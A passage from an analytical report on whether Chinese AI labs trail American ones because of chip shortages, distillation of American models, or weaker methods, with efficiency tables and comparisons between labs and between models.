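|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 3.8 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 290 to 720 billion |

Olmo 3's worked examples came to about 20 billion tokens, so the MiniMax and Alibaba figures are large enough to make a real difference to post-training. Lambert considers DeepSeek's use of Claude negligible. The token count is close to what DeepSeek used to distil R1 into Qwen, but by 2026 DeepSeek already had its own reasoning models and had less to gain from that much text. The counts exclude other labs' models and any use of Claude that Anthropic didn't detect.

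Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced some of the DeepSeek traffic to particular researchers and matched some of Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax while the company was still training a model. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. These details are specific and would be risky to invent, but Anthropic has described the evidence without publishing the records. It also competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls. In the same post it argues that people wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed.

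The American government endorsed the accusations in September, when the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026). The agencies name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and allege that they took billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say distillation is the core of these companies' development and greatly shortened the time it took. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

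Copying probably took place on a large scale, since Anthropic and OpenAI reported it separately. The evidence that it is the core of Chinese AI development is much weaker. The agencies infer this from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. They don't estimate how much the copying improved a lab's models, and the number of tokens the lab collected doesn't show this.

Some of the dates don't fit either. The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3, including Grok 4 and GPT-5. Both came out in the summer of 2025, months after the original V3 and R1. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but not for the December 2024 training run whose cost the agencies dispute. It could have used GPT-4 and GPT-4o for that run, since both were already out.

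The agencies say in their advisory that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect, because of the timing. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, and Freifeld reported that Anthropic had disabled Fable worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted it on 12 June. If distilled text belongs at the start of a long post-training process, five weeks is very little time. Lambert's account is more plausible, unless the agencies have unpublished evidence. Older Claude models, which they also list, could still have contributed.

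On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China went further than the advisory, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees drew on hearings, classified briefings and agency advisories. They cite the September advisory among their sources. The companies that gave them documents were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. All three use Chinese models and would know little about how Chinese labs trained them. The report therefore adds little independent evidence on distillation for an outside analyst, whatever the classified briefings contained.

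China rejects the accusations. In July its commerce ministry said that those about Kimi K3 "lack any actual evidence", according to a translation of its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026). The ministry pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases. A short interval makes it harder to copy the newest American model, but a lab could have copied the one before it. After the September advisory, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to self-reliance in science and technology, according to Xinhua's *Spokesperson dismisses accusations that Chinese AI firms "copy" U.S. technologies* (2026). Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026) reported that Mao also said she hadn't read the specific reports.

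The commerce ministry called the September accusations groundless too, but it defended distillation as a common practice that American companies also use, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). That defence leaves open whether the six companies distilled American models. The ministry is right that American companies also copy from rivals. The American lab Thinking Machines used text from the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the post-training of its model Inkling, according to Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*.

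Some analysts attribute China's progress to better methods. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) quotes Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum, who says Chinese labs cut the computation needed for attention about tenfold. Attention is the step in which a model compares each piece of text with the others. This is real know-how, but it can't explain a high efficiency figure that comes from the 6ND rule, because that rule leaves out most of attention's arithmetic.

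### Correcting the measured efficiency

Nobody knows how much any Chinese lab gained from distillation, so the sensible approach is to try several values:

follower's own efficiency = measured efficiency ÷ saving from distillation

Epoch AI judged the saving from copying to be several-fold, so the table below tries factors of two, three and five. If the saving is larger than a follower's measured efficiency, its apparent lead in know-how becomes a deficit. The first two rows use the hypothetical follower that lags by seven months, with effective compute growing twelvefold a year. The last two use the low and high estimates for R1 relative to OpenAI's o1.

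| Case | Measured | Saving of 2× | Saving of 3× | Saving of 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader used 4.3 times the compute | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Leader used 10 times the compute | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| R1, low estimate | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| R1, high estimate | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

In the second row, the follower seems to have much better methods than the leader. Correcting for a twofold saving from copying leaves it slightly ahead, and correcting for a threefold saving puts it behind. R1's high estimate holds up under all three corrections, but its low estimate holds up only under the smallest. R1-Zero shows that DeepSeek could produce long reasoning without copied examples, so a small correction is probably right for R1. The guess about o1's compute is still the weakest part of that comparison.

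The correction also increases the lag. The follower in the second row used distillation and still trails by a factor of 4.3 in effective compute. Without distillation, the gap would be 4.3 times the factor by which distillation cut the compute it needed.

| Saving from distillation | Gap without it | Lag without it | Share of that gap due to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3× | 7 months | 160% |
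| 2× | 8.5× | 10 months | 107% |
| 3× | 13× | 12 months | 90% |
| 5× | 21× | 15 months | 75% |

So a seven-month lag could hide one of a year or more. Even with a fivefold saving, the tenfold difference in compute still explains three-quarters of the larger gap. Allowing for distillation can therefore reverse the conclusion about the follower's methods while leaving the chip shortage as the main cause. But if the leader had used only 4.3 times the follower's compute, a fivefold saving would mean that methods explained slightly more of the gap than chips.

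Analysts can easily over-correct for distillation. Leading labs also distil their own models, sometimes from stronger ones they never release, so the analyst should divide only by the follower's extra saving. If distillation cuts the follower's compute needs fourfold and the leader's twofold, the right divisor is two. Some analysts will already have allowed for shared progress with a fast catch-up rate, such as the 16- or 60-fold yearly declines in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimates. Those rates include models that learned from stronger ones, so they already remove some of the benefit of copying, and dividing again would count that part twice.

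The saving also has to match the tests used to measure the lag. The correction could be far above five if the tests use problems like those in MATH, but almost none might be needed if they use unpublished tasks unlike anything in the copied data.

### Signs of copying and signs of skill

Copied ability tends to be narrow. A White House memo from April 2026 said that distilled models can appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks", according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. A lab that relies on copying should therefore do well on popular tests and on the skills it collected data for, and worse on held-out tasks, obscure facts and long assignments. Moonshot conceded something similar when it launched Kimi K3, saying that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were noticeably better to use, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon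 Valley*.

A lab that tunes its model to public benchmarks gets the same pattern without copying anyone. Comparing skills is a better check than comparing tests. Anthropic says that MiniMax's requests concentrated on coding and using software tools. If MiniMax's next model improved much faster on held-out tests of those two skills than on tests of other skills, distillation would be a likelier cause than benchmark tuning. The result would be only suggestive, because MiniMax might also have worked harder on coding and tool use for commercial reasons.

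Traces in a model's writing can show whose text it learned from, but not how much it gained from that text. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude in their outputs, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's text. Researchers have also compared the words that different models overuse, and one reading of the results is that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Epoch AI doesn't know how much weight to give this, and mentions suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on DeepSeek's data.

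Evidence of skill is easier to interpret. A follower can't have copied an ability that no available model had, so a clear lead in some field on held-out tests points to its own methods or data. A published method that other labs reproduce without a teacher model and a large reinforcement-learning system that works are also good evidence. Lambert judges from Chinese labs' open research that they have excellent reinforcement-learning systems of this kind, despite their lack of chips.

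The most informative test would be to cut off a lab's access to rivals' models and see whether its progress stalls. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent labs and milder for large technology companies, which have plenty of their own data. If that is right, Moonshot and MiniMax should slow down more than ByteDance, mainly in the skills they had been copying. A lasting slowdown across every skill would fit a chip shortage better, but the licensing rule of November 2026 could cause such a slowdown at the same time. The answer would also take several months, because a lab can keep training on text it has already collected.

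## Comparing labs that differ in only one respect

Estimates of one lab's efficiency depend on guesses about the leader's compute and about how much the follower copied. A direct comparison between labs avoids some of those guesses. If two labs use similar methods but one has far more chips, any large difference between their models probably comes from the chips. If their models differ even though they have similar chips, the cause is more likely their methods.

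Labs with different numbers of chips also have different staff, goals and customers, and any of these could explain a difference in results.

### ByteDance and DeepSeek

Pilz and Khan estimate that ByteDance's Seed lab has access to about ten times as much compute as DeepSeek. Both labs are Chinese, recruit from the same pool of researchers and face the same export controls. If chips were the only thing holding Chinese labs back, Seed should have a clear lead over DeepSeek.

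ByteDance has more chips than any other Chinese company, according to 陈 and 高 (2026) in *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型，张一鸣：不蒸馏、别被Coding这种短期热点影响*, but it doesn't appear to have better models than its Chinese rivals. 钛媒体's *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型* (2026) put ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro 21st on a global ranking of language models, where Moonshot's Kimi K3 was second and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max was fourth. ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, admitted to staff that the gap with the leading foreign models had widened. The lab's previous model, Seed 2.0, had a muted reception in February, and by then Z.ai's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 were clearly better at coding, according to 陈 and 高.

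That ranking doesn't compare Seed with DeepSeek directly, but each can be compared with Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs DeepSeek V4 Pro 0424* gives Kimi K3 60 points and the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro 45. An August update raised DeepSeek's model to 53, according to Willison (2026). On a test of office work, Surge AI scored DeepSeek's updated model at 59.7 and Kimi K3 at 56.5. Kimi K3 solved 13.4% of the tax tasks in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 6.9%.

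By late August, DeepSeek was close to Kimi K3 on some tests and well behind on others, and it was probably ahead of Seed. In July, when only its April version was available, DeepSeek may not have been ahead of Seed. Seed's rank of 21st also doesn't show how many points separated it from the models above it. The safest conclusion is that having ten times the chips hadn't given Seed a visible lead. Epoch AI guesses that an earlier ByteDance model, Doubao Pro, was also inefficient for its size.

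Seed's goals explain part of this. Its Seedance 2.0 video model, released in February 2026, quickly gained a reputation as the world's best. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, praised it at a staff meeting in July, said he could accept lagging models for a while, and warned against letting the current enthusiasm for coding set the lab's direction. A lab that puts its effort into video will rank lower on language models than you would expect from its chips.

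Serving users also takes up chips. ByteDance's Doubao assistant has more than 200 million daily users, and its cloud business has about half of the Chinese market for access to models. Image and video models account for more than half of the tokens ByteDance processes. But these demands would have to be enormous to cancel a tenfold advantage. Suppose Seed uses half its chips to serve users and half of the rest for images and video. It would still have about 87,500 B300-equivalents for language models, which is 2.5 times DeepSeek's entire stock, and DeepSeek also uses some of its chips to serve users.

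The dates of the chips matter more, because Pilz and Khan's figures describe late 2026 and Seed trained the models in question earlier. *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线* (邓 and 张, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report from May that ByteDance was considering capital spending of $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027, the latter about four times its 2025 total. That implies it spent about $25 billion in 2025. If ByteDance went ahead, many of its present chips arrived too late for Seed 2.0. Leaked minutes attributed to DeepSeek's founder describe a similar late delivery at DeepSeek, so the ratio between the two labs in early 2026 could have been larger or smaller than ten.

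Distillation is probably the most serious confounder. Zhang Yiming has refused to let Seed train on rivals' outputs. 钛媒体 reports that he rejected the idea in at least three internal debates, held after DeepSeek released R1, after ByteDance deployed Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and after Kimi K3 came out. According to a report by The Information, relayed in *消息称张一鸣反对通过蒸馏手段来提升字节 AI 模型能力* (杨, 2026), ByteDance employees see this refusal as one reason their language models trail those of other Chinese labs. The American agencies' September advisory named six Chinese companies but not ByteDance, which is consistent with Zhang's reported refusal. If distillation reduced a rival's compute needs three- to fivefold, it would offset about half to 70% of a tenfold chip advantage on a logarithmic scale. DeepSeek may have gained less, since Lambert considers its use of Claude negligible.

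Staff turnover is another difference. More than 70 people left Seed in about a year, around 30 of them for Tencent, according to DoNews' *字节Seed*. Seed has also had teams competing on the same problem, which divides the chips among them. Its managers are now trying to stop this competition.

Seed still has plenty of engineering skill. In a December speech published by 王 (2026) in *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*, Zhu Wenjia, who helps to lead Seed's post-training, said that a training system Seed built in 2023 reached more than 55% utilisation. DeepSeek reached about 35% on V3, although V3's many experts make it harder to keep chips busy. In late 2024 Seed also proposed Hyper-Connections, a way of passing more information between a network's layers, which made a mixture-of-experts model learn 1.8 times as fast. DeepSeek, which has fewer chips than Seed, developed the idea further and used it in V4. A lack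 of such methods therefore can't be what holds Seed back.

Zhu said a fairly large gap remained between Seed and the leading labs, and attributed it to the leaders' head start, accumulated research and engineering experience, resources and data. Zhu cited industry estimates that the leaders pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use. That ratio is plausible for DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that training V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the model has 49 billion active parameters according to Artificial Analysis (2026), so the 6ND rule gives about 33 trillion tokens.

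At least half of the leaders' data may be synthetic, and Zhu thinks a lab might have to generate 1,000 trillion tokens to get 100 trillion good ones. Generating that many with a model the size of V4 Pro would take about 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as much as training V4 Pro took. A lab needs know-how to choose the good tokens, but it also needs a great many chips to generate them.

The contrast between Seed and DeepSeek is therefore good evidence that extra chips don't bring a lead quickly or automatically. DeepSeek might still gain a lot from Seed's chips, though, because it would use them differently.

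### American labs with plenty of chips

American companies face no export controls, so the ones that fell behind despite having money and chips are a test of whether chips are enough. Meta is the best-known case. It released Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout in April 2025, 12 days after DeepSeek updated V3.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.0 |
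| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 137.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 133.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 130.5 |

Scout took about a quarter more compute to train than the updated V3, a Chinese model, and scored 6.6 points lower. Scores for models that, like these, don't reason at length before answering have risen by about six points a year, so Scout was about 13 months behind. This gap is hard to explain by anything except methods or data.

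Maverick's result is less damning because it equalled the original V3 three months later with a third less compute, which is roughly what shared progress alone would predict. Meta also chose to make both models small. Its Llama 3.1 405B had taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, 17 times as much as Maverick, so the Llama 4 results don't show what Meta could do with all its chips. Meta had planned a much larger Llama 4, called Behemoth, but Epoch AI notes reports that Meta discussed abandoning it in favour of a closed model. Problems with methods at large scale or a change of business strategy might explain that.

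Meta's older models are clearer evidence of a know-how shortage. In September 2024 Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B matched the two-month-old Llama 3.1 405B with about a fifth of the compute. After allowing for shared efficiency gains of three- to tenfold a year, Alibaba was 3.4 to 4.1 times as efficient as Meta. The scores have wide error ranges, but the gap is large and favours a Chinese lab.

Meta then recruited many researchers from its rivals in mid-2025 for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 154.6 on the ECI. OpenAI had first reached that level with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, so Meta was just under four months behind. Llama 4 Maverick had been almost seven months behind OpenAI's first reasoning models. Meta's gap to the top score also shrank, from 12 points to three.

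This improvement is what we would expect if Meta had lacked know-how and the new staff brought it with them. But Meta could also have used far more compute for Muse Spark than for Llama 4. Epoch AI lists no compute estimate for Muse Spark, so we can't rule this out. Reasoning methods had also become widely known in the year between the two releases, and Meta could have learned them without hiring anyone. The improvement is some evidence for the know-how explanation, but nobody outside Meta can say how much of it came from the recruits.

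xAI had no shortage of chips either, and Epoch AI judges its Grok 3 and Grok 4 inefficient for their size. Grok 3 took 100 times as much training compute as DeepSeek-R1 and scored slightly lower, but the comparison is unfair because R1 is a reasoning model and the version of Grok 3 that Epoch AI tested is not. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which also doesn't reason at length, took 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scored 137.6, below Grok 3 at 139.1. (This compute estimate is about a tenth of the one in Mertens and colleagues' regression.) OpenAI was the leader at the time, so Grok 3's poor return on compute was not unique to xAI. Much of that poor return came from using compute for pretraining just as reasoning began to yield larger gains.

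Grok 4 is a better test because it is a reasoning model. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that it used 7.6 times as much training compute as GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored three points higher. Grok 4 matched the score of OpenAI's o3, which had come out just under three months earlier. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, xAI used its compute less than a tenth as efficiently as OpenAI, yet it was less than three months behind. Grok 4.20, released in February 2026, was about two months behind GPT-5.2 Pro, though a beta of Grok 4.3 scored five points lower in April.

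If those compute estimates are roughly right, xAI made up for weak methods with a huge number of chips. It stayed near the frontier but didn't lead. A lab with xAI's methods and DeepSeek's chips would have been much further behind, so these models are as much evidence for the importance of chips as for the importance of know-how.

Amazon's Ergo, from December 2026, raises the same question because it trails Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months on Raschka's count, even though Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses and Moonshot is a Chinese start-up. Amazon's total chip stock is a poor guide to what its model team had, because Amazon rents most of its chips to customers, including Anthropic. Amazon may also have wanted a cheap model more than a strong one, and Moonshot may have copied from Claude. Ergo shows that owning chips doesn't guarantee a good model, but without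 knowing Ergo's training compute, an analyst can't tell whether Amazon's methods were worse than Moonshot's.

Know-how seems to spread quickly among labs that have chips. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year from March 2023. According to Epoch AI, o1's lead was the second longest but lasted only a little over three months, even though o1 introduced a new way of training models. Chinese labs may learn such methods later, since few researchers move to them from American labs. But if a rival with enough chips can match a breakthrough in three months, secrecy alone is unlikely to explain a lag of six or seven months.

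### Open models with similar training compute

When developers publish a model's parameters and training details, outsiders can match models by compute and date. Any remaining difference in performance should come from methods, data or copying. The table lists models from 2025 that Epoch AI estimates took between 3 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (10²⁴ FLOP) | ECI score | Error range |
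|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July | 3.0 | 140.4 | 137–146 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July | 4.8 | 145.0 | 142–152 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August | 4.9 | 140.6 | 135–147 |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | September | 4.4 | 141.0 | 133–147 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November | 4.2 | 146.1 | 143–152 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December | 4.2 | 146.6 | 144–153 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | December | 4.4 | 143.8 | 140–149 |

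The most closely matched Chinese and American models are Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They came out 11 days apart and took almost the same compute, but Qwen3 scored 4.4 points higher. Scores rise 14 points a year, so that lead is nearly four months of progress. Effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so Alibaba got about 2.2 times as much from each FLOP as OpenAI did.

This result is weaker evidence against an American lead in methods than it first appears. The error ranges overlap, so the true difference could be zero. The comparison also makes Alibaba look better than it should, because Alibaba was releasing one of its best models, while gpt-oss was a side project for OpenAI. gpt-oss was small enough to run on a single high-end chip, and OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model that anyone could take apart.

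The Chinese models are easier to compare with one another. Moonshot and DeepSeek released models within a month of each other with equal training compute, and their scores differ by half a point. Z.ai's GLM-4.7 scored about three points lower, well within the margin of error. Chinese labs seem to have reached similar efficiency by late 2025, as one would expect if they use each other's published methods.

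Nvidia's Nemotron and the academic Olmo 3 are harder to classify. Nemotron 3 Ultra solved 4.9% of the tasks on Surge AI's tax test, slightly fewer than DeepSeek V4 Pro. Nvidia makes the chips that other labs are short of, so it is another lab with ample chips but no leading model, though the test doesn't compare the two models at equal compute. Olmo 3 did well with a sixth of its rivals' tokens, partly because of distillation, but it used too little compute to compare with these larger models.

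Matching by training compute also hides differences in model size and tuning. Willison reported that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' index in August 2026, one point below DeepSeek V4 Pro. Even if all 27 billion of its parameters are active, training it takes only about 55% as much arithmetic per token as training DeepSeek's model. Alibaba could have better methods, could have distilled the small model from its own larger one, or could have tuned it more closely to similar tests.

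Comparing DeepSeek's successive models holds more factors constant than comparing different companies does. Between December 2024 and December 2025, its best model went from 133.0 to 146.6 on the ECI, while its estimated training compute rose by only 27%. The top American score rose by about 11 points over nearly the same period, so DeepSeek narrowed the gap slightly. About half of DeepSeek's gain came in the first month, when it turned V3 into the reasoning model R1, a step it can't repeat. Copying may have contributed to the rest, and so may experiments, whose compute isn't included in the estimate. V4 Pro, released in April 2026, used more than twice the compute of V3.2 but scored only three points higher.

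Post-training alone can change a model's score substantially. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, DeepSeek's smaller V4 Flash rose from 40 to 50 on Artificial Analysis' index between April and July 2026 through further training of the same model, passing the larger V4 Pro, which had 44. Two labs matched on pretraining compute could therefore still differ by that much because of post-training.

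A cleaner test would rerun the labs' published recipes under identical conditions, which none of these comparisons does. For two labs, A and B, researchers would train each lab's model design on each lab's data at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, then measure each model's prediction error on text that neither lab used. If A's design reaches a given error with half the compute B's design needs on both datasets, A's design is twice as efficient. If both designs do better on B's data, B has the better data. Comparing results across the three compute levels would show whether either advantage grows with scale.

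At the speed DeepSeek achieved on V3, the 12 runs would take about 36,000 H800-hours, or roughly $72,000 at $2 an hour. Tuning the settings fairly for each recipe would add to the cost. A second stage could train the resulting models with reinforcement learning, using the same tasks and the same amount of compute for each.

The experiment still wouldn't measure skill at keeping huge runs stable, because V3's pretraining was 330 times larger than the largest of these runs. Outsiders could rank Chinese and academic methods against each other, but not against those of the leading American labs, which don't publish their recipes. Because DeepSeek's methods are public, Anthropic or OpenAI could run the comparison privately and may already have done so.

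### Sudden changes in chip supply

Following the same labs through a sudden change in chip supply avoids having to find two similar labs. If chips limit the labs, a cut in supply should slow their models' progress some months later, and an increase should speed it up. Methods usually change more gradually, so they are less likely to explain a sudden shift in progress. The comparison works only if the supply changes sharply on a known date and nothing else important changes at the same time.

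The H20 decisions of 2025 don't meet the first condition. After Washington approved sales again in August, Chinese regulators banned H20 imports to encourage the use of domestic chips, according to IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). An analyst who looked only at American policy would expect supply to recover in the autumn, when China was blocking the imports.

China's lag did grow in those months. Alibaba's July model was a little over three months behind o3. The next Chinese model to beat Alibaba's, Kimi K2 Thinking, came out in November and was almost seven months behind o3. By May 2026 the lag had fallen slightly, and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was six months behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The timing fits a chip shock, but the July lag was unusually short, and a three-point error in a score shifts the lag by two to three months. The H20 is also slow at pretraining, so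 losing it would mostly hurt serving and reinforcement learning.

The H200 would have made a far better test. IFP calculated that the chip was almost six times as powerful as the H20 and that no Chinese chip would match it before late 2027. It estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, and that unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to less than seven times. If China had received that many H200s and its labs had caught up within a year or so, that would have been strong evidence that chips had held them back. But the H200s that Washington approved got stuck in Hong Kong, so we can't tell from the models of 2026 how much the chips would have helped.

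*Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown* (Chang, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its Mythos and Fable models worldwide after new American export controls. This took away material for distillation but no chips. But Kimi K3 came out too soon afterwards to show whether Moonshot could do without American models.

By late 2026 access to both chips and know-how was tightening. The American advisory on distillation came in September, and Nvidia's limits on overseas rentals and the new licensing rule followed in November. That month Reuters reported that Z.ai was behind schedule and that the time between Moonshot's releases could double.

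From July 2025 to October 2026, Moonshot released a new model every 78 days on average. Doubling the interval would put the successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro in late March 2027 instead of early January. Moonshot's lag would then peak about two and a half months higher than before, even if the new model were as close to the frontier on release day as the last one.

The delays can't be attributed to either the chip limits or the distillation crackdown alone. The November rule came too late to have caused all of Z.ai's delay, since most of the training for a model due that month would have happened earlier. But Chinese labs were short of chips long before the rule, and suddenly losing rented chips could still delay the last stages of post-training. Losing access to American models could delay those stages too. Larger models also take longer to train, and Moonshot's and Z.ai's have been growing, so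 some delay might have happened anyway.

Comparing ByteDance's Seed with Moonshot and Z.ai could help to separate the two causes. If Seed really doesn't distil, the crackdown on distillation shouldn't affect it directly, but a chip shortage should. If Moonshot and Z.ai fell behind schedule while Seed didn't, that would suggest the crackdown was the cause, whereas a chip shortage would be more likely if all three fell behind. However, Seed has far more chips, so a shortage might affect it later than the others.

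Seed's own schedule will also be hard to judge, because it is attempting something new. According to 钛媒体, Seed had begun pretraining a model with up to ten trillion parameters by August 2026, more than three times the size of Kimi K3, and expected the work to take three to six months. 陈 and 高 report that one person close to Seed likened the attempt to a gamble. If Seed finishes the model without distillation and it comes close to the American frontier, that will be the best evidence so far that a Chinese lab can catch up mainly by using more chips. A disappointing result would be harder to interpret, since the chips, methods or data could each have fallen short.

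## Where chips and know-how affect each other

In the equation E = A × C, a lab's compute efficiency (A) depends on its training compute (C), so it is unrealistic to change C and hold A fixed. Labs use chips to find better methods, some methods save more compute in larger training runs, and a shortage of chips can lead a lab to invent methods that need less compute. The equation still works for comparing two models on a given date, but it is much less reliable for predicting what a follower would do with more chips, especially over several years.

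### How experiments turn chips into know-how

Suppose a lab's researchers have 20 ideas for improving a training method. They try each one on a small model, repeat the best five on a larger model, and use the two that still work in the next big training run. A lab with a tenth of the chips has to test fewer ideas, wait longer for results, or use smaller models whose results may not hold for larger ones. This year's model may not suffer, but by next year the lab will have found fewer improvements. An outsider who measures its efficiency will then see a shortage of know-how, even though the lack of chips caused it.

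The size of this effect depends on how much compute it takes to find an improvement, and published research suggests that it takes surprisingly little. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used in the papers that introduced them. Researchers could have developed about half of the methods with only eight H100 chips, or with no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. The experiments behind the Transformer, the network design that nearly all language models now use, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Barnett concludes that American chip controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

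That conclusion is probably too strong. The estimates leave out failed experiments, most of the later tests at large scale, and everything that closed labs keep secret. The compute used to develop each new method has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year, not counting methods that need almost no computation to test. If that continues, a typical new method will take 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. At the chip speeds assumed earlier for training runs, DeepSeek could do that much computation in two days on a fifth of its present chips, and OpenAI could do it in about an hour. DeepSeek could therefore run any one of these experiments, but it could run fewer of them than OpenAI, counting the ones that fail.

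Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, reasoning models and scaling laws (formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and training data). This fits the idea that having more chips helps a lab develop know-how, but both companies also had more money and could hire more of the best researchers.

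### Methods that pay off only at large scale

A small lab can know a method and still gain little from it. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained both at several sizes and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same prediction error. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

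Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to a typical 2023 training budget and estimate that the early Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. Dividing compute better between parameters and training data saved another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the total improvement they could explain, which was a factor of 3,360. Methods that help equally at every scale contributed less than a factor of ten. The exact factors are uncertain because the models in these experiments had at most 29 million parameters. But the two changes still explained most of the improvement when the researchers varied the measured difference in scaling by 25% in either direction.

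This can mislead anyone measuring A. In the same extrapolation, modern methods beat the LSTM by a factor of about 20 at 10¹⁶ FLOP and by 3,360 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. On average, the advantage grows 2.3-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. If two labs use identical methods but one has ten times the other's training compute, the larger lab looks 2.3 times as efficient when measured against the LSTM, but only equally efficient when measured against a small Transformer. Because the methods are identical, the apparent difference in know-how comes entirely from chips. An analyst can avoid this error by comparing the labs' methods directly, at the same compute.

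Small trials can also make a good method look bad. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) tested several methods on language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. One was sparse attention, which compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. It was about half as efficient as ordinary attention in the smaller model and nearly as efficient in the larger one. Multi-query attention, which saves memory by sharing stored information among parallel parts of the network, rose from 0.67 to 0.93 times the efficiency of ordinary attention. A lab with only enough chips for the smaller test would have dropped both methods.

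Two model sizes are weak evidence, and the paper's results aren't fully consistent. In the larger model, both methods ended with a lower prediction error than ordinary attention, which should mean a gain in efficiency, but the paper reports a slight loss. Sanderson and colleagues also found the opposite pattern in a combination of three methods that they class as independent of scale. It improved efficiency by a factor of 3.5 in the smaller model but only 1.8 in the larger one, so some methods favour the lab with fewer chips.

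Scale-dependent methods probably don't explain much of China's present lag. Sanderson and colleagues judge that mixtures of experts help most above 10²³ FLOP, and DeepSeek used one successfully in V3, which was trained with over 30 times that much compute. Chinese labs already train models large enough to benefit from the published scale-dependent methods. They could still be missing methods that work only at 10²⁶ FLOP or more, but if such methods exist, the leading labs haven't described them.

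### How scarcity encourages frugal methods

A shortage of chips can also lead a lab to improve its methods. DeepSeek's MLA, for example, compresses the record that a model keeps of every earlier token, which lets the same chip handle longer texts or more users. In 2025, DeepSeek researchers also helped develop a form of sparse attention. According to Sanderson and colleagues, it made attention nine times as fast when the model makes a prediction and six times as fast when training passes the error back through the model.

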